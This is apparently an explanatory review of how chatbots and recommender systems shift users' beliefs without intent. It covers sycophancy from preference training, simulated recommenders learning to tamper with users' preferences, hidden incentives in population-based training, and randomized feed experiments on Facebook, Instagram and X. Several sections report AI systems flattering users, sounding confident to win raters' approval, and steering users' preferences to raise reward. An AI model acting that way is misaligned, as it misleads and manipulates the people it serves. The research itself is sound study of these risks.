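# Influence without intent: how engagement signals and helpfulness can shape what users believe

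## What it means to influence beliefs without intending to

Influence without intent occurs when a system changes a person's beliefs without being designed or instructed to do so. Researchers first worried about it in recommender systems, the programs that choose the next video or post on a platform. They now also study it in chatbots, where training rewards replies that people like and a helpful answer can have a slant that nobody intended.

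Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has slept better since he began taking magnesium tablets two weeks ago, and that he gave up evening coffee in the same week. He asks why magnesium helps. The chatbot explains how magnesium acts on the nervous system, suggests a good time of day to take the tablet and congratulates him on paying attention to his sleep, but doesn't mention the coffee. Every sentence in the reply could be accurate, and the man got what he asked for. He had thought the tablets were probably responsible and is now sure, although he can't tell from his own experience whether the tablets or giving up coffee helped. The developer had no interest in what he believes about magnesium, and nobody instructed the chatbot to convince him.

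### Aim, goal, incentive and side effect

The developer's aim is what the people who build or run the system want from it. They may want satisfied customers or frequent visits without wanting anyone to hold a particular view of magnesium.

The system's own goal is harder to identify. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines intent without making any claim about machine minds. Under its definition, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This is difficult to test. One proposal the paper reviews, from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, counts an action as intended if the system performed it, had an alternative, and no alternative had a better expected result under the system's own model of the world. The last condition is hard to check because nobody can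 directly read a language model's model of the world. Another method is to test how the system's behaviour changes. If an experimenter changed what it takes to convince the man, and the replies changed so that they still convinced him, that would be some evidence of intent. Carroll and colleagues found no consensus on which method to use.

A training objective creates an incentive to change the user if doing so raises the reward, the score that training is designed to increase, whether or not anyone wants that change. Carroll and colleagues explain this with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from the system's decisions, through the things those decisions affect, to the reward. There is an incentive to change anything that lies on a path from a decision to the reward. In the magnesium case, the path would run from the reply to the man's confidence, then to a thumbs-up, then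 to the reward. This path exists only if more confident users give better ratings.

If the ratings depend only on politeness, the change in his confidence doesn't affect the reward and is a side effect of the reply. Further training on the same signal should strengthen influence that the reward favours, but there is no particular reason for it to strengthen a side effect. Changing the reward may remove an incentive to influence beliefs, but a slant learned from the training text could remain.

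A system with an incentive to influence people may still fail to act on it. Carroll and colleagues list several reasons, including too little data, training or capacity. A language model can also pick up manipulative habits without any incentive, by imitating text that contains them. A system that optimises over many steps has more opportunity to raise its score by changing people than one scored on a single reply.

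### Whether manipulation requires intent

Much of the literature calls this kind of influence "manipulation", but philosophers disagree about whether the word applies when the influence is unintended. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's widely cited definition says manipulation is intentional and hidden, and exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), likewise reserves the term for deliberately getting around a person's capacity to reason. The magnesium reply is not manipulation under either definition.

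Some human cases suggest that strictly requiring intent for manipulation is too demanding. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that manipulators need only want someone to do something and be reckless about how they get that person to do it, and that they need not be aware of this. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts work as an attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan has no conscious wish to do so. But Baron and Manne are writing about people, who have aims even when they fail to notice them.

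An algorithm that tries out notifications and page layouts and keeps whichever ones hold people's attention could settle on elements that people would call manipulative if a human designer had picked them. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sets out the available responses. One can drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, keep it and deny that the algorithm manipulates anyone, or say that the algorithm manipulates in a looser sense. One can also look for a lack of care, either in how the influence operates or in the designer who failed to guard against it.

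Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* gives the best-known account of manipulation based on lack of care. It defines a manipulator as someone who aims to get a person to do, think or feel something through some method, and who disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons they may have for it. This doesn't require deception, so a father can openly manipulate his daughter into cancelling a trip by telling her how sick with worry he will be. It does require an aim, which a recommender system arguably lacks. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) therefore replaces the aim with a function and renames the theory the "indifference view". On this view, YouTube's "watch next" feature is manipulative whatever its engineers intended, because its function is to keep people watching and its choice of videos isn't explained by a purpose of showing viewers reasons to watch them.

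The obvious objection is that a definition without intent counts far too much influence as manipulative. Klenk partly accepts this. On his account, parents who steer small children and officials who design helpful default options are manipulators, but he answers that manipulation is often permissible. He also concedes that avoiding an overly broad classification of generative AI systems as manipulative "remains a key challenge". Under a broad definition, calling something manipulative no longer implies that anything has gone wrong, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes about broad definitions in general. Carroll and colleagues raise a different problem for definitions that leave out intent. A system trying actions more or less at random during training might once do something covert, harmful and well rewarded, and it seems odd to call an accident manipulation.

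Klenk's test also doesn't clearly settle whether the magnesium reply is manipulative. The reply offers reasons, but the test depends on why the system produced that reply rather than another. For Klenk, a politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes is still a manipulator. If approval alone explains the chatbot's choice of words, the chatbot is in the same position. But people who rate replies also reward accuracy and clear explanation, so their concern for reasons may influence which replies the system produces. How much influence it has is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between chatbots.

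Lawyers face a version of the same dispute. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes that one might look for an AI system's intention in the designers, the product, the user, or the foreseeable effects, as in negligence law. In financial law, market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but need not be in the United Kingdom. Whether the reply made the man surer, and whether training favours such replies, are questions of fact that don't depend on which rule is right.

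### How developers train a chatbot

Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of books, web pages and other writing. The model can then continue almost any passage, and it has learned the habits of the people who wrote the text, including their errors and their ways of persuading. It is not yet much use as an assistant, so developers usually then train it on examples of good replies.

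They then collect human preference data. A rater sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. From many thousands of such choices the developer trains a reward model, a second model that predicts which reply people will prefer and expresses the prediction as a score. In the usual formulation, if replies A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

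$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two replies have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A reply that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. The formula uses only the raters' choices. If raters prefer a warm reply that confirms the user's theory to a cooler one that mentions the coffee, the warm reply gets the higher score, and the reward model does not separately score whether it left the user better informed.

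The last stage is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Developers can also add other signals. One is user feedback, an explicit rating such as a thumbs-up, which OpenAI used in a 2025 update to its GPT-4o model. Another is an engagement signal, a measure of use, such as conversation length or return visits, that a system is trained or selected to increase.

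Carroll and colleagues argue that a system trained this way, without constraints, probably has an incentive to win raters' approval by any means available. They suggest this could explain why language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, since a confident tone may fool the rater. In 2023 this explanation was plausible but had not been shown by measurement. Who does the rating also matters. A paid rater who spends a minute on a stranger's question about magnesium won't live with the answer, so training rewards what looks good to the rater, and any effect on the eventual user comes from the model carrying that habit over. When users rate the answers themselves, the person whose beliefs may change also supplies the reward.

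Researchers worry most about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the evidence supports. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. Sycophancy can overlap with context-adaptive generation, in which a system answers the same question differently depending on what it knows or infers about the user. This can be harmless, as when a nurse and a ten-year-old get different explanations of a fever, but it can shape what users believe when a conservative and a progressive get different accounts of the same tax.

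The best way to study whether a chatbot influences users' beliefs without being told to is to test a default assistant, meaning the chatbot as shipped, with no added instruction to persuade, flatter or disagree. Experiments that instruct a model to persuade people show what it can do, but they are weaker evidence of what it does without that instruction.

### Four questions for any case

A claim that some system changes beliefs without intent breaks down into four questions:

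1. Does the signal reward replies that change beliefs?
2. Does training pick this up, so that the system produces more such replies?
3. Do the replies change beliefs, compared with a suitable control?
4. Does the change occur in ordinary use, and does it last?

A study can answer one of these questions well without addressing the others. A simulation may show that a signal rewards influence and that a model trained on it learns to exert influence, but involve no human participants. An experiment may show that agreeable replies raise people's confidence without showing how the replies came to be agreeable.

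The comparison with a control group needs the most care, because a change in people's beliefs after talking to a chatbot may not all be due to the chatbot. People think harder about a question once someone has asked it, they read the news between sessions, and those who first give extreme answers tend to give more moderate ones the second time. Suppose a group's average certainty rises from 55 to 67 on a 100-point scale after a chat, while a similar group that had no chat rises from 55 to 63. The chatbot's effect is then 12 minus 8, or 4 points. Randomly assigning people to the two groups makes it reasonable to treat them as similar.

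The meaning of the result depends on what the control group does instead of chatting. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, who rated a belief from 0 to 100, then either talked with a model for at least five turns or turned over static information cards, and then rated the belief again. The cards favoured one side too, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of a conversation compared with slanted reading, not compared with no information. (Their model had a covert goal, so the study is useful here for its design and tells us little about unintended influence.) The same problem arises with recommender systems, where Carroll and colleagues ask whether "no recommender" should mean a random feed, posts in order of date, a competitor's product or no platform. To learn whether sycophancy in particular made the man surer about magnesium, the right comparison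 would be a chatbot that gives him the same facts but agrees with him less.

Even a well-measured effect on belief may be harmless, because learning something true also changes what a person believes. A news recommender that keeps its readers informed has this effect, as does a program that teaches mathematics. Researchers therefore have to judge the direction of the change against the evidence. This is feasible for a question with a known answer but much harder for a political one, where, as Carroll and colleagues point out, deciding which shifts are harmful is itself a value judgement. Researchers also need to measure confidence separately. The man kept his opinion about magnesium but became surer of it than his evidence allows, and a yes-or-no survey question would not detect that change.

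Ordinary use differs from an experiment in ways that could make the effect on beliefs larger or smaller. Participants discuss a topic that someone else chose, often once and for pay. Ordinary users choose their own topics and may return repeatedly, though many mostly want help with tasks such as writing an email. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible loop in which a person's existing beliefs shape what they ask, the system fits its answers to those beliefs, and the person grows more confident without any new information. The paper proposes a framework and reports no new data, so it gives a reason to look for the loop but doesn't estimate how common it is. The possible result is called belief drift, a gradual change in a user's beliefs over repeated use, beyond the change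 that would have occurred without the system. To detect it, researchers would have to follow users and a comparison group over the same weeks, because a few points of added certainty after one chat could fade within days or become the premise of the user's next question.

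## Simulated recommender systems that learn to change their users

A recommender system makes repeated recommendations to the same person, so what it shows on Monday can affect what that person clicks on Friday. Training accounts for this only if its horizon, the number of future steps that count towards the reward, is long enough. A myopic system, trained to maximise only the response to the next item, has no incentive to change its user, because any benefit would come too late to count. A system trained to maximise clicks over many steps can increase its reward either by learning what the user likes or by making the user easier to satisfy.

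### A constructed example

This example uses made-up numbers. Item A earns 0.5 clicks per showing, however often the platform shows it. Item B earns 0.3 clicks for each of its first three showings and 0.8 for each one afterwards, because the user acquires a taste for it. Over $n$ showings, where $n$ is at least 3, the expected totals are

$$A(n) = 0.5n \qquad B(n) = 0.9 + 0.8(n-3)$$

Over ten steps, A gives 5.0 clicks and B gives 6.5. They tie at five steps, with 2.5 clicks each, and B gives more over any longer horizon. A myopic system compares only the clicks from the next step, 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, so it keeps showing A.

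Reinforcement learning often has no sharp cut-off. It multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If the showings never end, B beats A when

$$0.3 + 0.5\gamma^3 > 0.5$$

which is true for any $\gamma$ above about 0.74. A myopic system has a $\gamma$ of 0, while the long-horizon systems in the two simulations described next have 0.99 and 0.999.

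These numbers don't depend on whether B is good for the user. The clicks would be the same if B were jazz or a series of conspiracy videos. The system needs only training data in which repeated showings of B came before a rise in clicks, not a model of the user's mind.

A myopic system can still change the user by accident. Recommenders often show some items at random to learn how people respond. If those trials include B three times, the user's click rate for B rises to 0.8. Once the system's estimates reflect this change, it will keep showing B, which is now the better choice even for a single step.

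### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023; earlier version 2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a standard learning algorithm would find this kind of strategy. They begin with a causal influence diagram and an example of what the system can't observe. Two students, Alice and Bob, clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends appear in the cover photos. The system has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

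The diagram therefore has a path from a recommendation, through the user's hidden interests ($\theta$ in the paper), to later clicks and so to the reward. If some interests produce more clicks than others, the system has an incentive to move users towards them.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. It is "learnable" if influencing $\theta$ would raise the expected reward. A system's policy is the rule that picks a recommendation in each situation. The system "exploits" user tampering if the same training would have produced a different policy if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

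The simulation has three news sources: left-wing, centrist and right-wing. A recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user and earns one point per click. There are five users. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. The "moderate left" user starts at 30% for left-wing, 25% for centrist and 10% for right-wing articles. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist user clicks on 40% of centrist articles and 20% of the rest.

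Recommendations can also change people in the simulation. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies that user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a ceiling of 75%. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users, and centrists don't change. This greatly simplifies a finding by Christopher Bail and colleagues that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

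The recommender learned through Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward for each possible recommendation in each situation and revises the estimate after every response. A situation consisted of six counts: how many articles from each source the user had seen, and how many of those the user had clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans used the simple version of Q-learning, without a neural network, because it provably converges towards the best policy.

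The policy it learned for left-wing users had three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles and could identify the user's type from the responses. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked. It spent the second half showing left-wing articles to users who had become more left-wing. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and mostly showed centrist articles to the centrist, whom no recommendation could change. It followed the same phases with simulated users it had not trained on.

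At the start, showing the strong left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one reduces expected clicks by 0.3. If the user reaches the ceiling, each later left-wing article gets 0.35 more expected clicks than it would have at the start. If a recommender had no influence on its users, showing them articles they rarely click for a quarter of the session would not increase total clicks, so the middle phase is good evidence that the policy exploits tampering.

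It is less clear how much the policy gained by tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans compare it with a crude policy that picks sources at random for the first ten steps and then sticks with whichever has the highest click rate, which earned a similar total reward. They find this worrying because repeated training runs kept arriving at the tampering policy even though another policy did about as well. But about a third of the random articles would come from the opposing side, so the crude policy also polarises users, though by accident. The simulation shows that Q-learning can find a policy that works by changing the user's preferences, but it is a poor guide to how much a platform would gain from one.

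The paper also uses "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, but a click probability is not a belief. A person who clicks on more left-wing articles may have moved to the left or may just be tired of right-wing headlines.

One possible remedy is to build a model of the user's original preferences and reward the system for the engagement this model predicts. The system would then gain no reward from changing the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that the model would go out of date. Someone who became interested in politics independently of the recommender would still get few political articles. A workable remedy has to distinguish the changes a recommender causes from those that would have happened anyway.

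### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to make that separation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). A preference shift is a change in what a user wants or chooses, caused by what the system showed them. Their method forecasts, before deployment, the shifts that a new recommender would cause.

Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method infers them from choices. It represents a user's preferences at time $t$ as a vector $u_t$ and an item as a vector $x_t$. The engagement value of the item is $x_t^\top u_t$, which is high when the two vectors point in the same direction. The user sees a slate, meaning a list of items, and picks one. The method assumes a known rule for how people pick:

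$$P(x_t = x) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta x^\top u_t}$$

Here $P(s_t = x)$ is the item's share of the slate, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the user picks the items they like best. The researchers train a neural network on past slates and choices. The network outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences, the rule turns that distribution into a predicted choice, and training reduces the gap between predicted and actual choices.

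To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers had it pick a slate, sampled a choice from the trained model, added both to the user's history and repeated the process. They averaged many runs to estimate the expected path of preferences. The estimates stayed reasonably accurate when the assumed choice rule was somewhat wrong, but got worse as the error grew.

A forecast doesn't settle whether a shift is unwanted. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good shifts. They list some that they are fairly willing to trust, which they call "safe shifts", and treat large departures from these as suspect. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the "natural" shift, the change that would occur if the user saw random slates, which stands in for having no recommender. The distance between an actual shift and a safe one is

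$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Suppose a recommender turns someone who likes cookery videos into someone who watches gambling videos. The gambling videos score well with the person's new preferences and badly with the old ones, so the distance is large. Subtracting the distances for both safe shifts from ordinary engagement and rearranging the terms gives a new training objective:

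$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t + \nu_1\, x_t^\top u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t^\top u_t^{\text{random}}\right]$$

To score well, the chosen items must appeal to the user as they are now, as they were at the start ($u_0$), and as they would have become if shown random slates. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the last two matter, and the experiment gave all three terms equal weight.

The test used simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users with preferences near 80 or 270 degrees choose more predictably, so a recommender can earn more engagement from them, especially near 270. With random slates, preferences drifted mostly towards one of these regions. The long-horizon recommender drove them to the other region, and the myopic recommender pushed them the same way but less strongly. The table gives the total engagement value of the items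 users chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random slates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by leading users to items that originally had no appeal to them. The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement fell about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper describes this drop as slight, although the penalised recommender got less engagement than the unpenalised myopic one.

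These figures come from recommenders trained directly on the simulation's "true" users. A real company would probably have to train on the estimated user model instead. With that training, the penalty cut engagement from 6.40 to 5.48, about 14%, and the penalised recommender still scored far higher on the combined measure. But the estimated model overestimated how much the unpenalised recommender's items appealed to users' initial preferences, giving 1.28 when the true value was −0.08. A company relying on such estimates could underestimate a harmful shift.

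The choice of safe shifts is debatable too. A random selection from a catalogue full of angry political videos would also change people, so calling the result "natural" is questionable. The method could also penalise a recommender for showing a documentary that gave viewers a lasting interest in history, because it doesn't account for why a preference changed. Carroll and colleagues accept that it will penalise some harmless recommenders.

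### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how myopic training can fail to remove the incentive that long horizons create, though it seems the easiest remedy. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes. If a company judges a recommender by how well it predicts clicks, the recommender can improve by predicting better or by ending up with more predictable users. The second can happen even if no individual changes, because people whose tastes are hard to predict may leave.

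Krueger and colleagues call an incentive revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up the rewarded behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. A myopic learner, which is trained only on immediate reward, would still perform better later if it changed its users, but myopic training usually hides this incentive. Changing the training procedure can therefore reveal the incentive even when the performance measure stays the same.

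The procedure they examine most closely is population-based training, which trains many copies of a system in parallel. At regular intervals it ranks the copies, replaces the worst 20% with duplicates of the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each copy may be myopic, but a copy whose earlier actions made its later task easier will rank higher. Selection can therefore favour behaviour that improves later performance, even though no single copy is trained to do so.

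They demonstrated this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A myopic learner should always defect, and ordinary myopic learners almost always did. Under population-based training with large populations and short intervals, learners often cooperated, even though each still trained only on its immediate reward. When the researchers gave it a particular starting point, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 also ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs without a population, so setting the horizon to one step doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

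The same paper simulates a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article raises that user type's interest in the topic. Each type's loyalty to the platform changes according to how much it likes the top article, so some types come to dominate. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. The user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. At the same level of accuracy, population-based training produced more change than ordinary training when the recommender was more than 60% accurate, and less change below that level. The pattern also depended on the mix of users changing faster than their interests.

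Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through parallel copies of the environment so that a different learner gets the benefit of any change. It worked well in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the news simulation, where the user populations diverged and came to need different recommendations. They add that the underlying problem can arise whenever training uses human feedback, as it does for chatbots.

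### Real users and real platforms

These simulations show that a recommender can learn through training to act on an incentive to change its users, but they assume that users can be changed. In the news simulation, a user's interest in a topic always rises after an article about it. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that not all real settings will share this property.

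*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) instead models people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to protect their existing preferences. It proves that, under certain conditions, recommendations eventually stop directly affecting such a person's opinion. This result is also theoretical, and it doesn't show how many people behave that way.

Deployed recommenders also often have shorter horizons than the simulated ones. Researchers at YouTube and Meta had published work on reinforcement learning for recommendation by 2022, but Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues at Pinterest wrote in *RecoMind* (2025) that its use in web-scale recommenders "remains scarce". They blame the cost of rebuilding existing systems and the difficulty of exploring hundreds of millions of items. Their system plans over a single session. In a live test on a video platform, it raised the number of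 videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81% compared with conventional training. It learns from a simulator in which the description of the user's interests stays fixed while the list of recent items and responses changes. It could therefore learn that watching one video makes the next more appealing, but not that giving the user a new interest would increase engagement a month later.

*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, applied reinforcement learning to the long-run relationship between viewers and the people whose videos they watch. In late 2024 the company used the method for 20% of users on its short-video feed. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention, a measure of how many users come back, by 0.021%. According to the paper, even a 0.02% gain in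 retention is highly significant at that scale. A company that values gains this small is unlikely to accept a penalty that reduces engagement by 14% or 30%, although those figures are for simulated engagement, not real retention.

Pinterest has tried to increase return visits by optimizing for events that are easier to predict. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test, with about 12 million users in each group, of ranking items partly by whether people would come back to them after saving them. Clicks on such return visits rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) write that training directly on retention is difficult because return visits are sparse, come late and are hard to trace to any one recommendation. They looked for behaviour within a session that predicts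 later use, and found that saving items and following a chain of related ones, which they call a "rabbit hole", predicted it better than light browsing across many topics. Their method therefore gives a recommendation credit for saves and downloads later in the same session. Pinterest uses it in its home feed, related items, search and notifications.

Counting later clicks in the reward lengthens the horizon without requiring reinforcement learning. In the constructed example, if the reward for first showing B included later clicks in a ten-step session, it would favour B. A change in interests that took weeks to increase clicks would add nothing to the reward unless it also affected what people did during the session.

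Live tests may reveal a hidden incentive to change users. A company that compares two recommenders for two months and keeps the one with more return visits is selecting for long-term results, even if both recommenders optimize only for immediate rewards. A version that made its users easier to satisfy would have an advantage by the end of the test. This is an inference from the similarity between such tests and population-based training. The pressure is probably weak, because Krueger and colleagues found the effect mainly with large populations and frequent selection.

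Pinterest and Kuaishou don't represent the whole industry, and their published results don't show how YouTube, TikTok or Meta train their feeds today. The two companies report gains in how much people watch, save and return, but a platform can also increase these by serving existing tastes better. Finding out whether a feed changes people's views requires experiments that measure those views.

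## Experiments on live social media feeds

Many social media platforms order each user's feed by predicting which posts that user will respond to. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of response to a tweet, including replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). To test whether such ranking changes opinions, researchers have randomly assigned real users to different feeds and surveyed them afterwards. Unlike the simulations, these trials don't have to assume that users can be changed, or that the algorithm plans many steps ahead.

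### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to run experiments with academics, who chose the questions and had the final say over the writing. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues published one of these trials in *Science* in 2023. For three months, consenting users either kept the ordinary ranked feed or got a chronological one, with the newest posts first.

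The research team's summary, the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), reports that participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platforms each day than the average monthly user in the United States. Those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so removing the ranking cut their time by about a fifth.

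The chronological feed also changed what people saw. On Facebook, political content rose by 15.2%, from a base of 13.5% of the feed, and content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8%, from a base of 2.6%. Uncivil posts fell by 43%. On Instagram, political content rose by 4.8% and untrustworthy content by 22.1%, while uncivil posts didn't fall.

Political knowledge, how far apart people stood on political issues, and affective polarization, which is hostility towards the opposing party, did not change significantly. Attitudes also didn't change significantly in two related trials on Facebook. One reduced posts from politically like-minded sources, which supplied about half of the median user's feed, and had no measurable effect on polarization or belief in false claims. The other removed reshared posts, which cut political news by more than half and untrustworthy content by 30.6%. This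 did affect participants' beliefs for the worse. They ended up knowing less about the news, because reshares had been bringing them accurate information as well as rumours.

### The dispute over timing

Meta changed the ranked feed during the trial. Around the November election it introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to limit false claims of voter fraud, and the *Science* paper didn't report them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate Meta dataset to estimate the effect of these changes and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. The trial ran from 24 September to 23 December, so for much of it the chronological feed was being compared with an unusually strict algorithm. Readers could wrongly conclude from the results that Facebook's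 normal ranking protects people from misinformation.

Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. By a rough calculation, if the emergency changes lowered the ranked feed's figure by 24% throughout the trial, the normal algorithm would still have shown about 22% less than the chronological feed. But the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge in election rumours may have hidden part of the changes' effect. Facebook also withdrew several of the changes at the end of November or in early December and restored them after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January, according to Jackson (2024) in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*. Jackson co-wrote a leaked congressional memo that describes 12 of the 63 changes.

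Guess and colleagues replied that their results compare the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook used at the time, and that their overall conclusions stand. Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming about the changes. Courthouse News reported in *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* that Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much.

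The criticism weakens the finding about exposure more than the finding about attitudes, because the two groups still saw very different feeds and their attitudes didn't diverge. But a trial that compared the chronological feed with a milder algorithm than usual can't rule out an effect from the usual one. The Instagram result is also dated. Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that the trial came before Instagram's shift to a heavily algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021.

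### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, run without the company's help. In 2023 X let users choose between a chronological feed of the accounts they followed and the default algorithmic feed, which also shows posts from other accounts. The researchers recruited active US users through the survey company YouGov, recorded which feed each person already used, and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had started on the algorithmic feed and 1,206 on the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

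The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 moves someone in the middle of the group past about 5% of the others.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.000 |
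| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 |
| All policy and current-affairs attitudes combined | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 | 0.002 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except partisanship and affective polarization, while switching it off had no significant effect on any outcome. In raw percentages, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

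The comparison for switching off had three times as many people, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain why it showed no effect. For the combined measure, the estimate of 0.017 and p-value of 0.453 imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. A reversal of 0.12 would lie well outside that interval.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the accounts people came to follow. They used a browser extension to capture the first 100 posts in each feed for some participants. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, while those from news organisations were 58% less common. People who switched the algorithm on then began following some of the accounts it had shown them, especially conservative activists. By the end, 11.7%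 of them followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Even if they had gone back to the chronological feed, they would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the group that never switched.

People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts. Their feeds showed more posts from news outlets, but the share of conservative posts didn't change significantly. On this explanation, their chronological feeds still reflected choices they had made under the algorithm.

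The last step is an inference, because the researchers saw new users of the algorithm add accounts during the experiment but didn't see long-standing users do so years earlier. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from those who stayed with the default, for instance by wanting more control over what they see. Reweighting the groups to match on age, education and other recorded traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but it can't correct for unrecorded traits. It may also be that people who have changed their minds don't change them back within seven weeks, whichever accounts they follow.

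The experiment compared two feeds, so it can't show whether the conservative slant was intended. A deliberate choice could have produced it, but so could ranking by engagement, without anyone wanting it. Gauthier and colleagues say that their results depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, then Elon Musk. But they cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Musk bought the platform. The opinion shift seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

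### What engagement ranking selects

Milli and colleagues looked more closely at which posts Twitter's algorithm chose and whether users wanted them. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten the algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from.

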